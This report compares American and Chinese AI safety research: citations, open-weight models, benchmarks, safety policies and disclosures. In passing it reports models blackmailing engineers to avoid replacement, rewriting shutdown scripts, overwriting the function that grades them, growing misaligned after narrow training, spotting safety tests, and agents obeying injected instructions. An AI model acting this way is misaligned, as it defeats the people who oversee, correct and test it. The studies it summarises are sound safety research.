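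Blocking works only against tricks that someone has already noticed. It also doesn't show what the agent would do if it found an unblocked shortcut after release, which matters more for alignment. Xiaomi's training examples address that question more directly, because they are meant to change the model's habits as well as its opportunities to take shortcuts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey co-written by Xuanjing Huang of Fudan University, recommends closer supervision of an agent's intermediate steps, because checking only the final result leaves the agent free to take shortcuts along the way.

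DeepSeek has also worked on the problem of models looking up answers or exploiting flaws in the test environment, and AI Safety in China covered its methods in October 2026. The model that Concordia tested still showed some tendency to do this.

All these companies have a commercial reason to stop their models from cheating, because a coding agent that fakes bug fixes is a bad product. The same measures may also prevent the wider misbehaviour that Anthropic researchers, and later Jose and Stastny, found in models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. American developers could use the Chinese methods directly, since training environments for coding agents have similar weaknesses everywhere.

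### Crowded and neglected subjects

Concordia's 2024 survey found Chinese researchers strong on robustness and weak on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Interpretability has become more prominent since then. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* lists it with agent security and AI for science among the subjects of new technical papers in 2026. In late 2025, AI Safety in China highlighted work on safer protein-design models and on measuring self-replication by agents.

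Research on agent security grew especially fast in early 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw spread through China and several government bodies issued warnings about it. One danger was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a security framework from Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group that covers an agent's whole life cycle, an auditing tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute, and a flaw found and patched by researchers in Shanghai and Nanjing and at a government think tank. This work does more to protect agents from outsiders than to establish whether an agent is pursuing the right goal.

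Loss of control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, gets less official attention than misuse. According to AI Safety in China, one major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk in a safety report but ranked it medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control was unlikely in the near term. In 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, narrowed its published tests to factual errors and the security of coding models. In February 2026, it added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its benchmark. The first results from the expanded benchmark covered only agents that run on personal devices, many of which struggled to refuse malicious tasks.

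The largest gap is probably in companies' experiments on their own strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish such work, while leading Chinese companies had released safety results for only 31 of 857 models by September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). University researchers can study open-weight models but not a company's training runs or unreleased systems.

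### How original the work is

Critics call much of this research derivative, and its origins partly support that view. Safe RLHF joined two American ideas and used an American model. The Shanghai risk framework followed Western company policies. Even Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek drew on tests of blackmail and shutdown resistance that Anthropic and the American group Palisade Research had made prominent in 2025. American researchers chose most of the problems and many of the ways to measure progress on them.

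But most research builds on earlier work, in the United States as much as in China. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, was an adaptation of Meta's model. A derivative paper is still useful to American readers if it tells them something new, and several of the Chinese papers do. Safe RLHF provided a method and a data set that other researchers, including the Pennsylvania team, improved on. The elasticity paper is the strongest counterexample to the charge, because it proposed a cause for a weakness that earlier papers had mostly just demonstrated.

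Foreign researchers have taken up fewer whole lines of alignment research that began in China. Preference training, company risk thresholds and the study of models that deceive their testers all began in the West. The criticism is therefore fair about who has set the field's direction, but much weaker about individual papers.

### Political content

The other common criticism is that Chinese safety work is mostly about controlling what models say, which is largely true of the commercial market. In ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, the researcher Nick Corvino reports that a company must submit documents before it launches a chatbot to the Chinese public, including a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. Corvino posed as a student entrepreneur and found online vendors who would prepare the paperwork for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about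 $2,000 to $11,000). He concluded that much of what is called safety in China is closer to ideological compliance, and that regulators had so far rarely emphasised weapons misuse or misalignment.

The research on elasticity and on cheating agents does not depend on a political standard, and Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek covered cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia also runs a public monitoring platform, in Chinese and English, that compares 47 advanced models on safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, the results show that Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe answers than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Concordia publishes this without apparent difficulty. This suggests that the field is not devoted only to political control, since it would then have little reason to publicize such a result.

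Some alignment methods can serve both safety and censorship. In Safe RLHF, the cost model learns whatever the raters mark as harmful. The Peking University team's rating data has 14 categories of harm, and most of them, such as self-harm, child abuse and terrorism, would look familiar to an American company. One covers controversial political topics. As with ordinary preference training, a developer could use the method for censorship, in this case by training a cost model on that category alone.

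Some firms sell both compliance and alignment services. RealAI, for example, helps clients through the government's registration process and also offers services in interpretability and loss of control. Corvino notes that it often publishes high-quality research too. Compliance work may help pay for this research, though RealAI would not tell him how many customers it had.

### Funding and careers

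In an October 2026 essay for ChinaTalk, Corvino argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few established full-time jobs to apply for. EconoTimes points out that no available figures show how much support they receive. But Concordia's list of groups fits Corvino's account, since 20 of the 28 are at universities.

In the United States, philanthropists pay for much of the work outside companies. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant. China has large donors too. Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan estimated that Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. Companies gave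 more than three quarters of the total. Nobody has published the share that reached AI safety. Corvino argues that China's funding structure and its rules for non-profits favour established institutions.

Foreign donors cannot easily fill the gap. Chinese law requires overseas non-profits either to register an office in the country or to work through a Chinese partner, and the money for any temporary project must go into the partner's bank account. A foundation in San Francisco can send a grant to Berkeley in a few weeks, but to send one to China it would first have to find a Chinese institution willing to take responsibility for the grant. Since 2023, China's charity law has also stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party.

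The shortage probably affects what researchers study as well as how many there are. University groups need students and regular publications, so a new training method or a set of test questions suits them much better than a year-long investigation of one company's safeguards, especially if the company might later employ the students. American non-profits such as METR and Redwood specialise in such investigations.

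Commercial work is one way around the problem. DeepSeek, rather than a philanthropist, paid for Concordia's independent assessment, and AI Safety in China reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. But paid assessors can examine only companies that choose to hire them, and in-house researchers can publish only what their employers allow.

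## What citations show about who learns from whom

Citations are useful as evidence of uptake only if we know who is citing whom, but the most often quoted figures only count the citations each country's papers receive. A Chinese paper with 200 citations may have 150 from American researchers or none.

### How prominent each country is

The fullest figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from ETO, covers 2018 to 2023, and ETO's *Research Almanac*, a website last updated in August 2026, covers 2019 to 2024. Below, the "most-cited tenth" means the 10 percent of each year's articles with the most citations.

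| Period | American share of articles | Chinese share of articles | American share of most-cited tenth | Chinese share of most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

Much of the apparent halving of the American share is probably an artefact of the data. The earlier share, 40 percent of 30,000 articles, comes to about 12,000. The newest tables list 11,829 American articles for a period two years later. That number should be much higher, because ETO also reports that American output grew by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024. A likely reason is missing information, since some articles have no recorded country and the shares of the ten largest countries now add up to only 57 percent.

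Comparing the two countries within one edition is safer. In the newest tables, 13.9 percent of American articles (1,643 of 11,829) and 13.5 percent of Chinese articles (916 of 6,772) are in the most-cited tenth. A Chinese safety article in English is thus about as likely as an American one to be highly cited, and the United States has more highly cited articles mainly because it has more articles. American articles average more citations, 48.1 against 35.5. Part of that gap is probably due to age, since Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and newer articles have had less time to collect citations.

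Eight institutions appear both among the ten largest producers of safety articles and among the ten with the most highly cited ones:

| Institution | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Articles in most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
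| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |
| Google | 363 | 199.5 | 119 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 |

Tsinghua has more articles in the most-cited tenth than any other institution, although Google's articles attract far more citations on average.

ETO defines safety very broadly, including topics such as algorithmic fairness, explainable models and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), so these are not counts of alignment research. The Chinese total averages more than 90 articles a month, whereas Concordia AI, counting only work on the risks of advanced models, found about 15 a month in early 2024. ETO's analysts trained a machine learning model to identify the articles, and they warn that it makes mistakes. ETO also leaves out articles that have no English title or abstract.

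A narrower search gives a different balance. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for the phrases "AI safety" and "safe AI". Of the 608 records they analysed, 37 percent were American and 8 percent Chinese. Their search would miss a researcher who works on robustness but never uses either phrase.

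All these figures measure prominence. An article from Tsinghua could rank among the most-cited 10% of articles through Chinese citations alone, even if no American had read it.

### A balance index

Measuring exchange requires counting references in each direction and allowing for the size of each country's literature. A simple balance index does both:

balance index = (share of country A's references that go to country B) ÷ (country B's share of the literature)

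An index of 1 means that researchers in country A cite country B's papers as often as they would if they ignored nationality, and an index of 0.5 means half as often.

In an invented field of 1,000 papers, Americans wrote 400 and Chinese researchers wrote 120. Each paper has 30 references, chosen without regard to nationality. The Chinese papers contain 3,600 references, and 40 percent of these, or 1,440, are to American papers. The American papers contain 12,000 references, and 12 percent of these, also 1,440, are to Chinese papers. The index is 1 in both directions, yet the average Chinese paper cites 12 American papers, while the average American paper cites 3.6 Chinese ones.

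The difference between those averages comes entirely from the size of the two literatures and doesn't show that Americans are ignoring Chinese research. If the two countries stopped reading each other, Chinese authors would lose 40 percent of their sources and American authors only 12 percent, but this unequal dependence isn't evidence of biased citing either. If Americans cited Chinese papers half as often as chance predicts, they would make 720 such references, or 1.8 per paper, and their index would fall to 0.5.

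A low index doesn't prove prejudice either. If one country's papers were less useful on average, a fair-minded reader would cite them less.

### Who cites whom

No published study appears to measure citation between American and Chinese AI safety researchers. Azmi and colleagues map coauthorship between countries, but not citation. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examine links between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, grouping them by field instead of country. The closest evidence covers AI as a whole.

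*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) traces the references of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2012 to 2021. It assigns each paper to the United States, China or Europe by its authors' institutions. American papers made up 60 percent of the final set and Chinese papers 34 percent.

| Citing papers | References to American papers | References to Chinese papers |
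|---|---|---|
| American | 41% | 9% |
| Chinese | 34% | 21% |

Dividing by the cited country's share of the set gives an index of 0.57 for Chinese citation of American work (34 ÷ 60) and 0.26 for American citation of Chinese work (9 ÷ 34). These levels are misleading by themselves, because both countries also score below 1 when citing their own papers. Many references went to papers from other places or to older papers from outside the conference.

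A better test is to compare how much the two groups cite the same literature. Chinese researchers gave 34 percent of their references to American papers, about five-sixths of the share that Americans gave. Americans gave 9 percent of theirs to Chinese papers, less than half the share that Chinese researchers gave. This suggests that Chinese researchers used American work almost as much as Americans did, while Americans used Chinese work much less than Chinese researchers did.

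The set probably included too many Chinese papers, but this comparison does not depend on their number. Zhao and colleagues identified institutions through a database run by a Chinese company, and discarded 43 percent of the papers because the database listed none of their authors. Chinese institutions accounted for only 17.5 percent of NeurIPS papers in 2021. The team also removed papers from large corporate laboratories and papers by authors from more than one region, which left 1,792 of the original 9,460. Dropping the joint papers probably made the two communities look more separate than they were.

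Research on science as a whole shows the same imbalance. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 million papers from 2000 to 2022. Its model predicts how often researchers in one city will cite those in another, based on how many papers each city publishes, how readily the cited city's work attracts citations in general, and the distance between the cities. The paper attributes any remaining difference to a preference between countries. Chinese researchers' preference for American work far exceeded American researchers' preference for Chinese work, which was close to zero. Because the model already accounts for how readily each city's work attracts citations, lower quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

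In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied how citations between countries changed over time in nearly two million AI papers. For each year, they compared the real citation network with 500 random networks that kept each country's average volume of citations and number of partners. Citations between the United States and China rose steadily, and since 2008 they have outnumbered those between any other two countries. But they rose more slowly than the random networks predicted, and the shortfall grew between 2000 and 2021. The study combines citations in both directions, so it can't show which country's researchers cited the other's less than expected. The NeurIPS figures suggest that American researchers accounted for most of the shortfall, though those figures cover only one conference.

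### Home bias

Researchers everywhere tend to cite their compatriots, and critics of Chinese science often argue that this inflates its reputation. CSET's *Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, which covers publications up to 2019, found that highly cited Chinese AI papers received only 35 percent of their citations from outside China. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) likewise reports that Chinese AI research gets half or less of its citations from abroad, while American research gets more than half.

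But these percentages depend heavily on how much a country publishes. In the invented field above, Chinese papers receive 12 percent of their citations from China. If Chinese researchers wrote 400 of the 1,000 papers instead of 120, the figure would rise to 40 percent even if no one became more inclined to cite papers from their own country.

Deng, Ma and Liu (2026), in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, separated home bias from the effect of volume using some 45 million papers from all fields. To estimate the share of domestic citations expected from volume alone, they randomly shuffled the links between papers while keeping each paper's publication year and its number of references and citations. The actual share was higher than expected in every major country they studied. China's ratio of actual to expected share has been falling for about fifteen years and is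 no higher than that of other large producers. Deng and colleagues did not adjust for subject, so some of the remaining bias may reflect fields in which China leads and its own papers are the best ones to cite.

In the NeurIPS set, American authors cited European papers more often than Chinese ones, even though there were six times as many Chinese papers. A preference for American work therefore cannot fully explain why Americans cite so little Chinese work.

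### Language, timing and subject

Leaving out Chinese-language papers distorts the index for both countries. CSET's *Counting AI Research* shows how adding CNKI, a large database of Chinese-language research, changes national totals. An English-only count understates China's share of the literature, which makes American researchers look more attentive to it than they are. It also misses the references in Chinese-language papers. If those go mostly to other Chinese work, Chinese researchers will seem more outward-looking than they are.

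Because papers cite earlier work, China's share of citations should be divided by its share of the field's papers when the cited work came out. Suppose China produced 5 percent of a field's papers in 2020 and 15 percent in 2025. An American writing in 2025 who drew all her references from 2020, without regard to nationality, would give China 5 percent of them. Dividing by China's 2025 share would produce an index of 0.33 and make her look biased against Chinese work.

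The NeurIPS study is also old for such a fast-changing field. In 2025, China overtook the United States in papers presented at the conference, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). American authors may cite more Chinese papers now because there are more good ones to find, but confirming this would require a new count of citations.

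The two countries also work on different subjects. Zhao and colleagues point to tracking several people at once in video, an active topic in China that many North American researchers avoid because of concerns about surveillance. CSET found that the United States had a disproportionate share of top papers in AI ethics and safety, and China in general computer vision and surveillance. Topics also differ within safety. An American who studied interpretability in 2024, when Chinese research on it was weak, had few good Chinese papers to cite. A fair index for alignment would compare papers on the same narrow topic, though the numbers might then be too small to mean much.

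Subject matter only partly explains who cites whom. Deep forests, a general alternative to neural networks developed at Nanjing University, had more than 600 citations by 2022, mostly from Chinese researchers.

### Joint papers and Chinese-born authors

Citation studies count joint papers in incompatible ways. If a paper's first author works at Tsinghua and its second at Berkeley, ETO would count it once for each country, Deng and colleagues would count it as Chinese, and Zhao and colleagues would leave it out. Under fractional counting, which Azmi and colleagues used for co-authorship, each country would get half. Depending on the method, a citation to this paper by a Stanford researcher could count as domestic, foreign, half of each, or not at all.

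Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2022) counted 9,660 American–Chinese AI papers in 2021, five times as many as in 2010 and more than for any other pair of countries. But WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found only 141 such papers among the 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, or less than 3 percent. Gallo and colleagues found that co-authorship, like citation, had fallen further below the level expected by chance.

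Joint papers are more important than a simple count would indicate, because researchers who work together also share tacit know-how. These papers also tend to be influential. CSET found that 24 percent of both countries' highly cited AI papers in 2019 were American–Chinese collaborations. A study that excludes joint papers so that it can assign each paper to one country therefore loses some of the strongest evidence of exchange.

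Databases assign a paper to the author's employer, so they count the work of Chinese-born researchers at American institutions as American. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and found that 57 percent had taken their first degree in China. Nearly a third of this group worked outside China. For every researcher with an American first degree who worked in China, about 30 with Chinese first degrees worked in the United States.

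When a Tsinghua graduate at Stanford publishes an alignment method and a team in Beijing uses it, a citation count shows China learning from the United States. That is correct for the institutions, but China paid for part of the author's education, and the United States gained a researcher whose contribution never appears as a citation of Chinese work. Counting citations by employer therefore probably understates what the United States receives from China, although in this case it receives people rather than published findings.

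Wu and colleagues followed 8,179 scientists who changed countries once and compared them with similar scientists who did not move. The movers soon wrote most of their papers with people in the new country, but the mix of countries citing them changed only slightly.

### Courtesy citations and uncredited use

A citation may reflect very little learning. Authors add some citations to please reviewers, to show that they know the field, or because everyone else cites the same paper. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* reports that most AI safety and AI ethics papers that referred to the other field did not engage with its ideas. *Mind the Gap!* relies on co-authorship instead, partly because citations are an imperfect sign of how researchers received an idea.

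Courtesy citations probably overstate how much Chinese researchers learn from American work more than they overstate the reverse. American researchers wrote many of the founding papers in alignment, which are the ones people cite out of habit. A Chinese paper on preference training will almost certainly cite OpenAI's early work, even if its authors learned the method from a Chinese textbook.

Companies sometimes use methods without citing them, so citations understate uptake, perhaps more in the United States than in China. Xiaomi and DeepSeek describe their training methods in technical reports with long reference lists, whereas the leading American developers keep most of their methods secret. If an American company had adopted a Chinese method for stopping coding agents from cheating, outsiders would probably not know.

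Patents show part of what companies draw on. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (2026) found that Chinese AI patents had much stronger citation links to American AI patents than other Chinese patents did. The test covered only Chinese citations of American patents, so it can't show whether American inventors draw on Chinese ones. Companies also have little reason to patent many alignment methods, which are often small changes to training data or scoring.

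Another approach is to count the tools that researchers used. WIRED found that Meta's Llama models were a key element of the research in 106 NeurIPS papers with authors at Chinese institutions, while Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 63 with authors at American ones. Such mentions are less likely than citations to be made out of courtesy. The count covers all of machine learning, and using a Chinese model is different from adopting a Chinese idea about alignment. Still, the exchange looks far less one-sided by this measure than in the reference lists of 2012 to 2021.

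## Open models, evaluations and company disclosures as channels of exchange

Outsiders can study a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, only by sending it questions and reading the answers, or by using any retraining service the company sells. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it on any data, compare the retrained copy with the original, and record its activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing an answer. Many alignment experiments need this access, and Western researchers often get it from Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen.

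### Experiments on Qwen

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers discovered it in early 2025 after training models to write insecure code. The effect was weak in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, where about 6 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned and a third of all answers made little sense.

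Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, wanted a cleaner example, so they trained Qwen2.5-14B on thousands of pieces of bad advice about medicine, money or dangerous sports. They then asked it open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. Up to 40 percent of the answers were misaligned, and 99 percent were coherent. The effect appeared even in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop.

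The same group then looked for the cause inside the model. They averaged Qwen's activations over its misaligned answers, did the same for its aligned ones, and took the difference:

v = average activation (misaligned) − average activation (aligned)

This v is a direction in the space of activations. The researchers could remove it by subtracting, from each activation a, the part that pointed along v:

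a′ = a − (a · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The team found the direction in a version of Qwen with nine small add-on sets of weights. Six contributed to misbehaviour in general, and two only to misbehaviour on the subject of the training. Removing the direction also suppressed misaligned answers in other models, which the team had trained on different bad advice. The separate training runs had apparently produced much the same internal change, which a developer might learn to detect or block.

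In the reward-hacking study that used Qwen3-4B, the researchers needed the weights to train the model and read its activations. They gave it programming problems and left a loophole that let its code overwrite the function that graded it. The model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps. The researchers then repeated the training with various countermeasures, such as penalising detected cheating or discarding those answers. One of their detectors was a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. With an accurate detector, the model ended up programming about as well as one trained without the loophole, but with weaker detectors some runs still ended in a lot of cheating.

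Researchers have also used censorship in Chinese models to study dishonesty. They usually test lie detectors on models they have trained to lie, but that dishonesty may not resemble the kind that arises in ordinary development. In 2026 Helena Casademunt and colleagues instead used Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally give correct answers, so they evidently contain the information. Training them on general examples of honesty made them more truthful, though no technique removed every falsehood.

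Relying on one family of models is risky. In 2025 researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 21 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 points when rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards did not help Meta's Llama in this way. A result that holds only for Qwen may therefore reflect something in Alibaba's earlier training, which outsiders cannot inspect. Turner and colleagues guarded against this by repeating their experiment on Llama and Google's Gemma.

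### What a commercial release contributes

Chinese companies did not release these models to help alignment researchers. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese developers earn little from text services at home, so their growth depends on foreign demand. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model.

A commercial motive does not make the models less useful. Turner and colleagues would have learned the same things from Qwen if Alibaba had released it out of generosity, and American companies also gain customers and recruits by publishing safety research. A released model should therefore count as a contribution of research material, but not of findings, because Western researchers did the experiments. The benefit is also smaller than the amount of use suggests, since researchers could have done the emergent misalignment work on Llama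 or Gemma.

Open models also used to flow from the United States to China. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories at first built their models on Meta's.

Open weights also carry risks. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that their popularity exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. American companies use them anyway. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area* that Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen and that the coding tool Cursor has used a version of Kimi.

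Companies' motives for releasing open models affect whether they will keep doing so. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Maxwell reports that the Trump administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and that two Republican lawmakers have opened an investigation into that use. Neither step would stop a university from downloading Qwen.

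### American tests in Chinese hands

American companies and universities supply tests more than models. For example, in May 2025 Anthropic described a blackmail test in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. In the test, the model learned that engineers planned to replace it and had the chance to blackmail one of them. A month later Anthropic ran a version of the test on 16 models from several companies and released the code. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96 percent of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. DeepSeek thus received a free safety test of its own model, and in 2026 Concordia AI used the same benchmark in the assessment that DeepSeek commissioned.

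Concordia's risk monitoring platform relies even more on American tests. Its first report, covering the third quarter of 2025, compared models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's English summary, names the tests behind the results. American institutions built most of them:

| Test | Main builders | What it measures | Result in Concordia's first report |
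|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | Top cyberattack score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval 2 | Meta | Exploiting software flaws | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Stanford | Solving hacking exercises | Top score rose from 25 to 40 |
| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse, San Francisco | Practical biology | Two models beat experts at planning cloning experiments |
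| StrongReject | Berkeley | Resistance to jailbreaks | 40 percent of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Honesty | Only four models scored above 80 |
| SciKnowEval | Zhejiang University | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40 percent of models refused more than 80 percent |

This is a clear case of Chinese researchers using American work. It also produced something for American readers, because Concordia ran the same tests on models from both countries and published the results in English. It found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much more capable than other models but no safer. Concordia has since reported that protection against misuse improved in early 2026 while safety against loss of control stagnated. In July it launched a second version of the platform. The European Union's AI Office also chose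 Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

Publishing a test can make it less useful, because its questions may end up in the training data of later models, which may then recognise the scenario. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's model often showed test awareness on the blackmail benchmark and a similar one about shutdown. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a similar result from Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore that ran a version of Anthropic's test on several models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent on the laboratory's measure of this awareness. Such findings matter to Anthropic too, because they suggest that good scores on its published test may mean less than they seem to.

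### From Anthropic's policy to DeepSeek's

Safety policies have spread in a similar way. An American company's policy typically states which dangers the company tests for, what level of ability would trigger stronger safeguards, and how the company will revise the policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these documents, which gives other developers a template. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia borrowed from such policies for their risk framework in 2025. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek published a 12-page policy on 3 December 2026 that refers to the red lines in the framework's second version.

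DeepSeek's policy covers when it is safe to release model weights, which nobody can recall once they are out. Most American policies cover this question only briefly. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation, and loss of control.

- If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, DeepSeek can release its weights under standard procedures (level L1).
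- If it matches or beats the best open model but not the leading closed ones, DeepSeek must analyse whether it nears a red line, reduce the risks, test it without guardrails, consider a phased release and get approval from an ethics committee (L2).
- If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can release the weights only if the analysis shows a documented margin of safety below the red lines (L3).

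Comparing a model with existing ones is sensible, because a model adds little danger if attackers can already download a stronger one. But it also means that a model's level can change when competitors release new models. If DeepSeek had a model slightly better at hacking than any open rival, it would be at L2. If Moonshot then released a stronger one, DeepSeek's model would drop to L1 without having become any safer. If every developer followed this rule, each release could make the next one easier to approve.

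DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and has not promised to publish its full analyses for the most capable models. METR notes that the policies of xAI and Magic, two American developers, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Still, a Chinese company has offered a detailed procedure that an American developer of open models could copy or improve, though it is too recent for anyone to have done so.

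### Chinese readers of Western essays

Ideas about AI risk have a much larger Chinese audience than the tests do. An AI Frontiers study by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined 61 mainland Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays. Six covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, 13 covered *Situational Awareness*, and more than 20 each covered *AI 2027* and Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The last two essays probably reached over a million readers each.

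About 85 percent of the items took no position on the essay they described. The study treats this as serious and sympathetic engagement, which seems fair for the long, faithful summaries, but a neutral summary doesn't imply agreement. Only 43 percent of the items mentioned the rivalry between the United States and China, though it is a central theme of all four essays. The figure was 60 percent for *AI 2027* and 18 percent for Amodei's essay. One financial news service translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

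These omissions probably reflect self-censorship by editors and writers, since the originals remain freely available in China. As a result, many Chinese readers read about the technical worry of losing control of AI without seeing the argument for keeping China behind. This may be no great loss for alignment, because a developer can learn why a capable model might resist correction without reading about export controls.

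The study does not show that any Chinese developer changed its practice after reading the essays. The essays deal more with strategy and forecasts than with methods for aligning a model, so they are most likely to affect which problems people take seriously. This could in turn influence Chinese regulation, because Sheehan found that academics and journalists bring foreign debates into policymaking there.

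### What companies disclose

On safety tests, the leading American companies disclose considerably more than the Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asks a panel of seven experts to grade companies on their safety practices. The panel for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Beijing. These are its grades for the American and Chinese companies in the three areas closest to disclosure:

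| Company | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D+ | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Zhipu | F | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |

The gap is mainly between three companies and everyone else. xAI got the same grade for sharing information as Zhipu and Alibaba. Some of the indicators also favour Western companies, because they reward signing the European Union's code of practice or reporting to a process run by the G7, which China does not belong to.

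The most quoted Chinese figure, that developers had published safety results for only 31 of 857 models (3.6 percent), also needs care. China Economic Review reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted releases by nine companies from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Only nine models had results at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure. Companies may have tested some of these privately, and a count that starts in 2021 includes many models too weak to be dangerous. No matching count exists for American companies, so the figure cannot be used to compare the two countries.

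Neither the grades nor the count reflects a sudden increase in Chinese disclosure in late 2026. Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised to release the weights and system cards within days. The card ran to 81 pages and included independent tests of the most serious risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to Thorbecke. Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and released its weights in stages, while Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek's policy requires future model cards to state which risks the company evaluated and why it released the model.

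The few releases so far do not establish a regular practice, but they weaken the claim that Chinese companies publish nothing of value about safety. The test will be whether the companies publish bad results as well as good ones. DeepSeek did so once, when an assessment it had commissioned reported that its model rewrote shutdown scripts.

Chinese state bodies know more than they publish. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) tested the coding safety of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high-risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. In *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes that most of the academy's reported results are anonymous. For example, the academy found that one Chinese reasoning model produced 200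 percent more harmful content under attack. It didn't name the model, so an American company that runs a Chinese model can't tell whether the finding applies to its own.

### What American companies hold back

American companies withhold safety evidence too. In November 2026 METR published an independent assessment of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had seen internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

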